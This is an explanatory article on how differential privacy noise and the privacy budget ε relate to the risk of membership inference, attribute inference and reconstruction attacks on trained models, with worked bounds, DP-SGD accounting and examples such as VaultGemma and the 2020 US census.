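# How differential privacy noise relates to the risk of leakage from trained models

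## What does differential privacy promise about a trained model?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on a randomised computation that takes in data about people. The condition holds when the probability of each possible result is almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it to release tables from the 2020 census. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset". In machine learning, the computation is the training of a model, and the result is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers meet the condition by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), measures how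 strong the protection is, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Computing ε is now routine, but there is much less agreement on what a given value means for the people in the data.

### Why models leak, and what attackers try

Training lowers a model's error on the examples it sees, and nothing in that process separates general patterns from particular facts. The blog post *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* contrasts "smokers are more likely to have heart disease", which a hospital wants its model to learn, with "Jane Smith has heart disease", which the hospital does not want it to learn. A model can perform well on new patients and still leak, because performance is averaged over everyone, while a leak may affect only the few people with unusual records. A language model can leak by reproducing its training text, although it may also produce matching text because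 that text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that the open model OLMo 2 32B completed Wikipedia passages it had never seen, ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, about 24% as often as passages from its training data. A match is therefore evidence of memorisation only if it is more likely than a match with comparable unseen text.

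Membership inference, one of three kinds of attack that recur in the literature, means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's patient records, learning that someone's record was included effectively reveals their diagnosis. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) uses a strong version of the attack, in which the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model's error on that record resembles.

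Attribute inference means guessing an unknown attribute of a training record from the rest of the record. The standard example, described in *Robust Privacy* (2026), is a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker who knows the recommended dose and some background facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers. But to the extent that this guess relies on a general link between genes and dose, it works equally well on patients whose records the model never saw. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attack works better on patients in the training data. They gave a model of hospital records just enough of a patient's history to single that patient out, and counted how often its continuation contained a depression diagnosis the patient really had.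 At the best checkpoint, the rate was 16.4% for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it, so having a patient's record in the training data did not help this attack. The attack was fairly weak because the prompts were deliberately short and the diagnosis often came late in the record.

Reconstruction means recovering the record itself, exactly or approximately. For a language model, the attacker can supply the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether the model produces the next 50. Google ran this test with about a million passages on VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no exact or approximate matches. All the Gemma models that Google had trained without differential privacy produced some. Theorists often study an attacker who has much more information. In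 the game that *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) defines, the attacker has the model, a description of how it was trained and every record but one, and must produce the missing record. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) compares that attacker's success with a baseline, the success of the best guess made without the model.

### The definition

Write M for the training procedure, and D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

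Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the random choices M makes. An outcome is a whole trained model, so S might be the set of all models whose error on Jane Smith's record is unusually low. Leaving δ aside, Jane's record can raise the probability of any such set by a factor of at most e^ε and, because D and D′ can swap places, lower it by at most the same factor. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. If ε and δ were both 0, the data would have no influence on the model, so the model would be perfectly private but useless.

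The δ is a small allowance of probability by which the ε bound may fail. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, and Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain why in *How to DP-fy ML* with a worst case. In that case, each record has a chance δ of triggering an outcome that could not occur without it. Anyone who sees that outcome knows the record was in the data, and the expected number of such exposures is δn. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, point out that an algorithm that publishes one record at random satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. The Gaussian noise used in training does not fail in this catastrophic way, because when the privacy loss exceeds the stated ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds with a smaller δ.

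The phrase "differ in one record" leaves open both how the datasets differ and what counts as a record. Developers may compare datasets with a record added or removed, a record blanked out, or one record swapped for another. Ponomareva and colleagues treat adding or removing a record and blanking one out as equivalent in practice, and treat a guarantee for swaps as roughly twice as strong at the same ε. What counts as a record is called the privacy unit, and it can be one example, one document, or everything a user contributed. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

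Two properties make the definition usable. The first, post-processing, means that no computation on the model can weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the data. This includes compressing the model, querying it repeatedly, or attacking it with a method not yet invented. The second, composition, means that a series of differentially private computations on the same data is also differentially private, with a larger but calculable ε.

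Because differential privacy compares D with D′, it limits only inferences that depend on a person's data being in the training set. If a model establishes that smokers get heart disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about Jane, who smokes, whether or not she was in the data. Differential privacy does not prevent this, and it could not do so without making the model worthless. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with two patients, both aged 36. A model should suggest tuberculosis for the patient with weight loss and a cough, but it should not do so for the one with hypertension and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data, which is the kind of inference the guarantee limits.

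### A case where ε is the risk

In one simple setting, ε translates directly into a risk. A survey asks whether people have ever taken an illegal drug. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes on heads and no on tails. Survey researchers proposed this method, called randomised response, in 1965, four decades before differential privacy.

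The respondent gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. So someone who has taken drugs says yes with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for someone who has not, a ratio of 3. The ratio for answering no is also 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

One answer can therefore multiply an interviewer's odds that the respondent has taken drugs by at most three. A yes raises the interviewer's estimate from 50% to 75%, or from 10% to 25%. The survey can still estimate how common drug use is, because the randomness from the coin flips averages out over many people. If a share p of respondents have taken drugs, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 35% yes answers suggest a true share of 20%.

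In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) uses this case to argue that the privacy budget is easy enough to interpret. It is easy to interpret here because the secret is a single bit, there are only two possible outputs, and everyone knows the probability of each.

### One step of DP-SGD

Nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move a neural network's finished parameters, so noise added after training would have to be large enough for the worst case. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) observed in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that this much noise would destroy the model, so they limited each record's influence during training instead. Their method, DP-SGD, is now standard.

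Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the error fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and repeats. A step of DP-SGD goes like this:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N examples enters with probability q, the sampling rate, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch and clip it, replacing g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the clipping norm. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
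3. Sum the clipped gradients. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example moves this sum by at most C.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size qN, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Without clipping, one unusual record could produce a gradient large enough to overwhelm any fixed amount of noise. Clipping limits each record's contribution to C, so the noise's effect on privacy depends on σ, the ratio of its standard deviation to C. Doubling C at a fixed σ also doubles the noise, so ε doesn't change.

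Software called an accountant then computes ε from σ, q, the number of steps T and a chosen δ. More noise lowers ε. A smaller q also lowers it, because an example affects only the steps whose batches include it, and an attacker does not know which steps those are. More steps raise ε, because each update gives more noisy information about the same data, and someone who sees enough updates can average out some of the noise.

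How fast ε grows with T depends on the quality of the bookkeeping. The crudest composition rule just adds: T steps at (ε₀, δ₀) give (Tε₀, Tδ₀). This is valid but far too pessimistic. A better method starts from the privacy loss of an outcome, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is under D than under D′. Over many steps the losses add up, and each is random. Some noisy gradients point towards Jane's presence and others, by luck, away from it. The total therefore tends to grow more like √T than like T. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of ε, it is enough to choose

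σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant c. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 after 10,000 steps and 2.55 after 40,000, so four times the training roughly doubled ε. The best general composition theorem available at the time would have put the first figure at 9.34. The training run is identical under both calculations and leaks exactly as much, so part of any stated ε may reflect loose arithmetic. Less of it does today: Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, treat the current numerical accountants as exact up to rounding.

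Google trained VaultGemma with σ ≈ 0.614, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and 100,000 steps, which gave ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In any one step, the noise on a coordinate was typically smaller than the most a single sequence could contribute. That much noise would give weak privacy on its own, but the guarantee is stronger because each sequence was rarely sampled. If the 13 trillion tokens of training text were cut into sequences once, there were about 12.7 billion sequences, and each step drew roughly one in 25,000.

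The finished model is a function of the noisy gradients, so a privacy accountant's bound on what all the gradients together reveal also applies to the model. This follows from the post-processing property of differential privacy.

### One guarantee, two curves

A training run has infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs, since a larger ε always goes with a smaller or equal δ. Together they form the run's privacy profile, the function δ(ε). Practitioners usually report one point on it, and points taken at different δ are hard to compare. For example, Gomez and colleagues show that a realistic procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

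A trade-off curve expresses the same information in a form closer to what an attacker does. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, imagine an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether Alice was in the data. The attacker can err by declaring her present when she was absent (a false positive) or absent when she was present (a false negative), and can usually reduce one error rate by accepting a higher rate of the other. The trade-off curve f gives, for each false positive rate α, the lowest false negative rate any attacker could reach. If the output carries no information about Alice, f(α) = 1 − α, the same as blind guessing, and a lower curve means the output reveals more about her.

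A single (ε, δ) pair guarantees only that the curve lies on or above

max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)},

a shape made of straight lines. Randomised response sits exactly at its corner. An interviewer who takes every answer at face value is wrong about a quarter of the people who have taken drugs and a quarter of those who have not, and putting ε = ln 3, δ = 0 and α = 1/4 into the formula gives 1/4. Each further pair in the privacy profile contributes more lines, and the upper edge of all the lines together is the trade-off curve. The conversion works in both directions and loses nothing.

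A curve is awkward to print in a model's documentation. Gaussian differential privacy compresses it into one number, μ. Imagine receiving a single number and having to say whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if detecting Alice is at least as hard as that, or in symbols, if its trade-off curve lies on or above

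f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. These labels are judgements, but the figures behind them are not: at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%.

The choice of a bell curve has a mathematical basis. Adding Gaussian noise once, with noise multiplier σ and no sampling, gives exactly μ = 1/σ, and Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem showing that long compositions of small private steps approach the Gaussian shape. Gomez and colleagues checked the fit on a DP-SGD run from image classification. They measured how far they would have to shift the true curve before the reported summary no longer overstated the leak. The shift was 0.1% for μ and 21.7% for a single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵.

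### A bound on the worst case

Even a better summary describes the worst case. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including absurd ones, and for every set of outcomes, including sets no attacker would think to look for. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls all the training data except one record. Because the guarantee is so general, it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but for the same reason ε does not convert into the chance of a particular harm.

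Even in randomised response, what ε means depends on how many answers there are to choose from. Cyffers considers a survey in which people name their favourite emoji out of 3,790. At ε = ln 3, the value that let respondents tell the truth about drugs three times in four, they give a false answer 99.92% of the time. For them to tell the truth three times in four, ε has to rise to about 9.3, which many practitioners would call very weak protection. With trained models, ε is even harder to interpret, because it is extremely hard to predict which set of outcomes comes closest to the bound, or whether it would occur often enough to matter.

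Models trained without privacy noise can differ widely in how much they leak. Stibbe and colleagues attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's record and tested whether the trained model could recover it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model they deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000 on those patients. A model trained on 228,508 patients scored 0.549 at its best checkpoint. Neither model has a finite ε, so the formal guarantee does not distinguish between them.

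Cyffers argues that differential privacy is not at fault, because estimating privacy risk in context is hard for any method and most alternatives hide the difficulty. That seems right as a defence of the definition, but it does not help someone who has to approve a release. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model wants to know how likely it is that someone will learn Jane Smith's diagnosis from it. If the hospital trained the model at ε = 2, it knows that, apart from δ, including her record made no outcome more than 7.4 times as likely. It does not know which outcomes would expose her, or how likely they would have been without her record.

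## What does a given ε say about detecting whether someone's record was used?

For membership inference, ε limits how confident an attacker who sees the trained model can become that Jane Smith's record was in the data. Calculating this limit as a probability requires only ε and how likely the attacker thought it was before seeing the model. We don't need to know which trained models would expose her, because the limit holds for every possible model.

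### The bound at even odds

Suppose the hospital flips a fair coin, trains with Jane's record on heads and trains without it on tails. The attacker knows Jane's record, every other record and the training procedure, sees the finished model θ, and has to say how the coin fell. Leaving δ aside for the moment, Bayes' rule gives

Pr[in | θ] = Pr[θ | in] / (Pr[θ | in] + Pr[θ | out]) = 1 / (1 + Pr[θ | out] / Pr[θ | in]).

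Differential privacy keeps the last ratio at or above e^(−ε). The attacker's confidence that Jane is in the data therefore never exceeds

1 / (1 + e^(−ε)) = e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

a derivation that appears in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022). The same cap holds for confidence that she is out, so it also limits how often the attacker can be right. Randomised response with e^ε = 3 reaches the cap exactly, at 3/4, so no bound that uses ε alone can be lower.

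To bring δ back in, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, start from two constraints on the attacker's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR):

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). If the record is equally likely to have been used or not, the attacker's accuracy is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, so it is at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 10⁻⁵, δ raises this limit by at most 0.000005.

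| ε | e^ε | Highest accuracy at even odds | Highest confidence for an attacker who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.525 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.982 | 35.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.9997 | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 99.6% |

Earlier bounds were looser. According to *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), Samuel Yeom and colleagues proved in 2018 that accuracy cannot exceed e^ε/2, which sets no limit once ε passes 0.69. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) lowered the cap to 1 − e^(−ε)/2. At ε = 1, this cap is 82%, while Humphries and colleagues' formula gives 73%.

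Overestimating ε also raises the calculated limit on an attacker's success. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a classifier on purchase records and computed its ε by several accounting methods. Simple addition gave 125, a better composition theorem gave 12.3, and the most refined method gave 1. For an attacker with a 5% false positive rate, ε = 1 limits the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly flags) to 5% × e, or 13.6%. At ε = 12.3, the limit is above 99.99%. The attack they ran on this model reached 5.6%.

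### From prior odds to posterior odds

An attacker rarely starts at exactly 50%. Dividing Pr[in | θ] by Pr[out | θ] gives a version of the bound that works from any starting point:

e^(−ε) × prior odds ≤ posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reviews proofs of this kind for an attacker who knows every record but the target's. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) states the same bound in terms of the log of the odds, which can rise by at most ε.

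The last column of the table applies this to an attacker who gives Jane a 1% chance of being in the data. At ε = 4, this attacker will still think she is more likely absent than present, even though the even-odds bound looks nearly worthless. At ε = 8, that is guaranteed only if the attacker started below about one in 3,000. Someone who knows that Jane attended the clinic would start above 1%.

A developer with more data than it needs can lower the attacker's prior odds that a given record was used. If it trains on a secret random tenth of its records, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and at ε = 2 the attacker's confidence cannot exceed 45%, compared with 88% at even prior odds. Thudi and colleagues recommend this approach and found that it hampered a leading attack on two image datasets much more than a smaller ε did. However, the attacker can still multiply the prior odds by up to 7.4, and the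 benefit disappears if the attacker can find out which records the developer drew.

These bounds also assume that one record's membership is unrelated to the others'. If all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from another, an attacker can infer whether Jane's record was used from the group's combined effect on the model, which the one-record guarantee does not limit to a factor of e^ε.

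### What one pair leaves out

If a developer trains a model with Gaussian noise and reports ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the attacker's maximum accuracy is much lower than the 98.8% allowed by the bound above.

Take a procedure whose trade-off curve is exactly the Gaussian one with μ = 1. The formula for its privacy profile, which Dong and colleagues derived, is

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

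At ε = 4.4 this comes to Φ(−3.9) − 81.45 × Φ(−4.9), or 0.0000481 − 0.0000390 ≈ 0.000009, just under 10⁻⁵. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) also lists ε = 4.4.

Now let the attacker accept a false positive rate of 10%. On the full curve, the true positive rate is at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 1) = 1 − Φ(0.282) = 1 − 0.611 = 38.9%.

Someone who knows only the pair has to use the straight-line formula. At α = 0.1, the term that limits the false negative rate is e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α), or 0.0123 × 0.9 = 0.011. The true positive rate could then be as high as 98.9%. The same calculation at lower false positive rates gives:

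| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, full curve (μ = 1) | Highest true positive rate, pair alone (ε = 4.4, δ = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 81.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.82% |

The gap narrows because the (ε, δ) pair describes the curve exactly only at one extreme (and at its mirror image). There, the false positive rate is Φ(−4.9), about one in two million, and the attacker detects about one member in 21,000. A tiny δ is a sensible precaution against catastrophic failure, but it means that ε describes an attacker who almost never accuses anyone. Everywhere else on the curve, a reader who has only the pair must allow for the worst procedure that satisfies it, such as one that announces whether Jane was in the data and is correct 98.8% of the time. When Jane is equally likely to be in or out of the data, the most accurate attack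 on the μ = 1 procedure is right Φ(μ/2) of the time, or 69%.

Parts of the full curve are less reassuring. By Kulynych and Honkela's figures, if μ = 1 and a record is equally likely to have been used or not, an attacker who finds only 1% of the members can be right in up to 95.8% of the cases where they claim a record was used.

Gomez and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a published image classifier trained with σ = 9.4, T = 2,000 and q = 0.33 to a nominal ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 10% false positive rate, the full curve caps the true positive rate at 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair alone caps it at 99.95%. Both figures are consistent with the run's μ of 1.57. The first matches Φ(1.57 − 1.28) ≈ 0.61, and the second corresponds to ε ≈ 7.5, which this μ implies at that δ. The nominal ε = 8 would give 99.97%.

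### Why ε values at different δ do not compare

A procedure with μ = 1 has ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, 4.9 at 10⁻⁶ and 5.8 at 10⁻⁸. Because δ is usually set smaller for larger datasets, developers with more records will tend to report a larger ε for the same trade-off curve.

A guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than one of ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For Gaussian noise, Gomez and colleagues convert the first pair to μ = 1.26 and the second to μ = 1.31. Gaussian trade-off curves with different μ never cross between their endpoints, so the smaller μ gives more protection at every false positive rate. The difference is small. At a 10% false positive rate, an attack can reach a true positive rate of at most 49% under the first pair and 51% under the second.

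### Reporting μ instead

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ. Earlier researchers had estimated μ for DP-SGD with formulas that are exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and those estimates could understate the leak. The new method starts from the curve that a numerical accountant produces, which consists of straight segments between corner points (αᵢ, βᵢ). Exactly one Gaussian curve passes through each corner, and the reported value is the largest μ among them:

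μ* = maxᵢ [Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ)].

The point from the worked example, α = 0.1 and β = 0.611, gives 1.28 − 0.28 = 1, as expected. The largest μ, which takes microseconds to calculate, belongs to the lowest curve, so that curve passes on or below every corner. The curve is convex, so it also stays below the segments between corners. This μ therefore gives a valid guarantee, and no smaller μ would.

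The μ summary closely fits the full curve for most ordinary training runs. Gomez and colleagues consider a shift of under 1% between the two good enough, and the image classifier's shift is 0.1%. Within that 1% limit, the summary overstates the attacker's greatest possible advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. Their rule of thumb is that DP-SGD meets this standard when σ is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 falls outside the rule, so a μ for that model would need its own check.

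μ describes some procedures poorly, including randomised response. The coin-flip survey needs μ = 1.35, which allows a true positive rate of 16% at a 1% false positive rate, although the real limit is 3%. If all that is known about a procedure is one (ε, δ) pair with δ above 0, no finite μ can be guaranteed, because the procedure might sometimes reveal a record outright. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as the whole curve, next to ε.

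Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, show that both (ε, δ) pairs and μ can mislead when the noise is not Gaussian. They compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, at equal variance. Laplace noise looks far more private when reported as a pair (ε = 1 at δ = 0, against ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for Gaussian), but less private when reported as μ (1.03 against 0.71). Which noise protects better depends on the attacker's false positive rate. At a 1% rate, an attacker can detect at most 2.7% of members under Laplace noise and 5.3% under Gaussian noise, but at 50% the limits are 82% and 76%.

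They propose instead choosing a false positive rate, finding the cap on the true positive rate at that point, and reporting the ε that would give the same cap with δ = 0. For μ = 1 at a 5% false positive rate, the cap is 26% and the equivalent ε is ln(0.2595/0.05) ≈ 1.65, well below the conventional 4.4. The 2020 US census redistricting data, whose published ε of 19.61 had raised doubts about its privacy, have equivalent ε values of 4.25, 2.94 and 3.18 at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Part of the 19.61 arose because the Census Bureau summed separate ε values for people and housing units; converting the combined guarantee gives 17.44. An equivalent ε describes only the false positive rate it was computed for, so a developer could choose a rate that makes the privacy look stronger.

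Cyffers would keep the (ε, δ) pair, but argues that developers should use the tighter formats internally and convert at the end. A slightly loose conversion does little harm because what matters about a privacy budget is its order of magnitude. Cyffers also points out that no single measure can rank all procedures, and the crossing Laplace and Gaussian curves support this.

This seems a fair defence of rough comparisons, since the reversal between ε = 8 and ε = 6 amounted to two percentage points. It is less convincing when someone wants to convert ε into a risk. A cap of 61% means that the attacker misses at least 39% of members, while a cap of 99.95% means that the attacker may miss only one in 2,000. Orders of magnitude are also too coarse for this range, since the even-odds bound rises from 73% at ε = 1 to 99.995% at ε = 10. Developers can provide both formats by publishing σ, q, T and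 the sampling method along with the (ε, δ) pair, which lets anyone with a privacy accountant recompute the whole curve.

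## How does the risk change with what an attacker wants and already knows?

Membership inference is a yes-or-no question, so an attacker can often be right half the time by guessing. Most other secrets are harder to guess. Someone who wants Jane Smith's diagnosis has to choose among many diseases, and someone who wants her whole medical record has to choose among far more possibilities. The attacker's chance of success without the model, called the baseline, largely determines how well a given ε protects against each attack.

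Randomised response is the easiest case to calculate. A respondent who chooses among K answers under a privacy budget of ε gives the true one with probability e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε). In the emoji survey that Cyffers describes, K is 3,790, and people tell the truth three times in four when ε is about 9.3. In the table, ε stays the same and only the question changes, assuming that all answers are equally likely beforehand.

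| Question | Possible answers | Baseline | Chance of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 50% | 99.99% |
| Favourite emoji | 3,790 | 0.026% | 75% |
| A random nine-digit number | 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001% |

For the nine-digit number, the response makes a correct guess about 11,000 times as likely, but the chance is still only one in 88,000.

The interviewer's accuracy also depends on what they already know. Suppose they have learned that Jane's favourite emoji is either the heart or the thumbs-up. Jane's response is true three times in four. Almost all the rest of the time it is a third emoji, so the interviewer has to guess between the heart and the thumbs-up, and is right half the time. The interviewer is therefore right 75% + 12.5% = 87.5% of the time, even though the survey and ε are unchanged.

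### Reconstruction robustness

Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes built the baseline into a definition in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Their attacker knows every record but one and has a prior for the missing one, meaning a probability for each value it could take. A guess succeeds if it is close enough to the truth by some chosen measure of distance, and the baseline comes from the best guess based on the prior alone. A training procedure is reconstruction-robust if no attack succeeds with more than a stated probability. When δ = 0, differential privacy guarantees that

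success ≤ e^ε × baseline.

This bound is informative only when the baseline is below e^(−ε). Equivalently, the secret must have more than 1.44 × ε bits, where bits are the number of fair coin flips that would be as hard to predict as the secret. At ε = 10, the secret needs more than about 14 bits, which means the baseline must be below one in 22,000. A yes-or-no diagnosis has at most one bit, so the formula gives it no protection. A random nine-digit number has 30 bits, and the formula limits the attacker to a 0.002% chance of recovering it.

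For Gaussian noise, Balle and colleagues have a sharper bound. With a baseline of b, it comes to

success ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/b) − μ/√2)²),

as long as b is below e^(−μ²/2).

### A bound from the trade-off curve

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, replaced these formulas with one that uses the whole trade-off curve f:

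success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

It covers attribute inference, exact or approximate reconstruction, and singling out, which means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. The attacker again knows every record except Jane's. The proof has four steps.

1. For any set E of possible models and any neighbouring datasets D and D′, the trade-off curve implies Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ 1 − f(Pr[M(D′) ∈ E]). To see why, treat "the model is in E" as a test of whether the developer used D. The left side is the test's true positive rate, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] is its false positive rate.
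2. Fix one possible value z of Jane's record, and let E be the set of models that lead the attacker to a correct guess about z. Write a(z) for the probability of getting a model in E when the developer trains without z. When the developer trains with z, the probability is at most 1 − f(a(z)).
3. Average over the values z could take, weighted by the attacker's prior. Because f is convex, the average of 1 − f(a(z)) is at most 1 − f(the average of a(z)).
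4. The average of a(z) is the success rate of an attacker who looks at a model trained without Jane's record. That model cannot help with guessing the record, so the average is at most the baseline. Since 1 − f never decreases as its input grows, success is at most 1 − f(baseline).

The result equals the highest true positive rate a membership attack could reach at a false positive rate equal to the baseline, b. For a Gaussian curve with μ = 1, this is Φ(1 − Φ⁻¹(1 − b)). The 9.2% and 0.33% below are therefore the true positive rates already calculated for false positive rates of 1% and 0.01%.

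| Baseline | Balle and colleagues' Gaussian bound | 1 − f(baseline) | Largest increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98.4% | 84.1% | 1.7 times |
| 1/100 | 12.6% | 9.2% | 9.2 times |
| 1/10,000 | 0.44% | 0.33% | 33 times |

When an attacker's baseline chance of success is lower, the highest success rate possible with the model is also lower, but it can be a larger multiple of the baseline. Whether the final rate or the multiple matters more depends on the harm. For most purposes, a one-in-300 chance of guessing a password is low, even if it was one in 10,000 before. But the increase may matter if the attacker can try the guess on a million accounts.

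The bound is looser than necessary for secrets with only two possible values. At a baseline of 1/2 and μ = 1, it limits the attacker's success rate to 84%, but the best possible attack is right only 69% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues also give a separate formula for this case, which yields 69%.

If nobody knows the baseline, maximising the bound over all possible baselines gives the largest advantage. This equals δ at ε = 0 in the privacy profile, so an ordinary privacy accountant can compute it. For μ = 1, the largest advantage is 38 percentage points, at a baseline of 31%.

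The new bound also improves the limit on singling out. An earlier bound by Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim limits the chance of success to n(e^ε · w + δ), where n is the number of records and w is the share of the population that the description fits. With 1,000 records and a description that fits one person in 5,000, this limit passes 100% once ε exceeds about 1.6. For an equally rare description, Kulynych and colleagues' bound stays below 100% at ε between 10 and 20 and reaches 100% only near ε = 35. However, the two bounds assume different attackers. Cohen and Nissim's attacker does not know the dataset and succeeds by singling out anyone in it, while Kulynych and colleagues' attacker is after one particular missing record.

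### What the attacker knows beforehand

The same secret can have different baselines for different attackers. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with a patient's HIV status and two kinds of attacker from the literature on releasing medical data. A "marketer" targets nobody in particular and guesses from how common HIV is in the population. A "journalist" can look up a particular patient in public sources and guess from that patient's demographics. If the demographics are informative, the journalist has a higher baseline and a higher bound on success.

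But attackers who know more do not always have more to gain from the model. An attacker who is already 99% sure of the truth can gain at most one percentage point. For δ = 0, *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* proves that confidence about membership can rise the most when it starts at 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). The rise is from 38% to 62% at ε = 1, and from 1.8% to 98.2% at ε = 8. As ε grows, the attackers who can gain the most are those who knew less at the start.

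### The 2020 census

The US census illustrates how much the choice of bound can matter. The Census Bureau divided its privacy budget among geographic levels, and *Assessing Statistical Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private, Hierarchical Count Data* (2022) puts the states' share at about 35%. Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level release by itself. It satisfies ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated how many percentage points it could add to an attacker's success at the worst possible baseline:

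| Method | Largest advantage |
|---|---|
| The (ε, δ) pair alone | More than 99 points |
| Balle and colleagues' method | 73 points |
| The trade-off curve | 52 points |

The noise is the same in all three rows. Even the lowest figure allows a large gain, and an attacker could also use the tables for other geographic levels.

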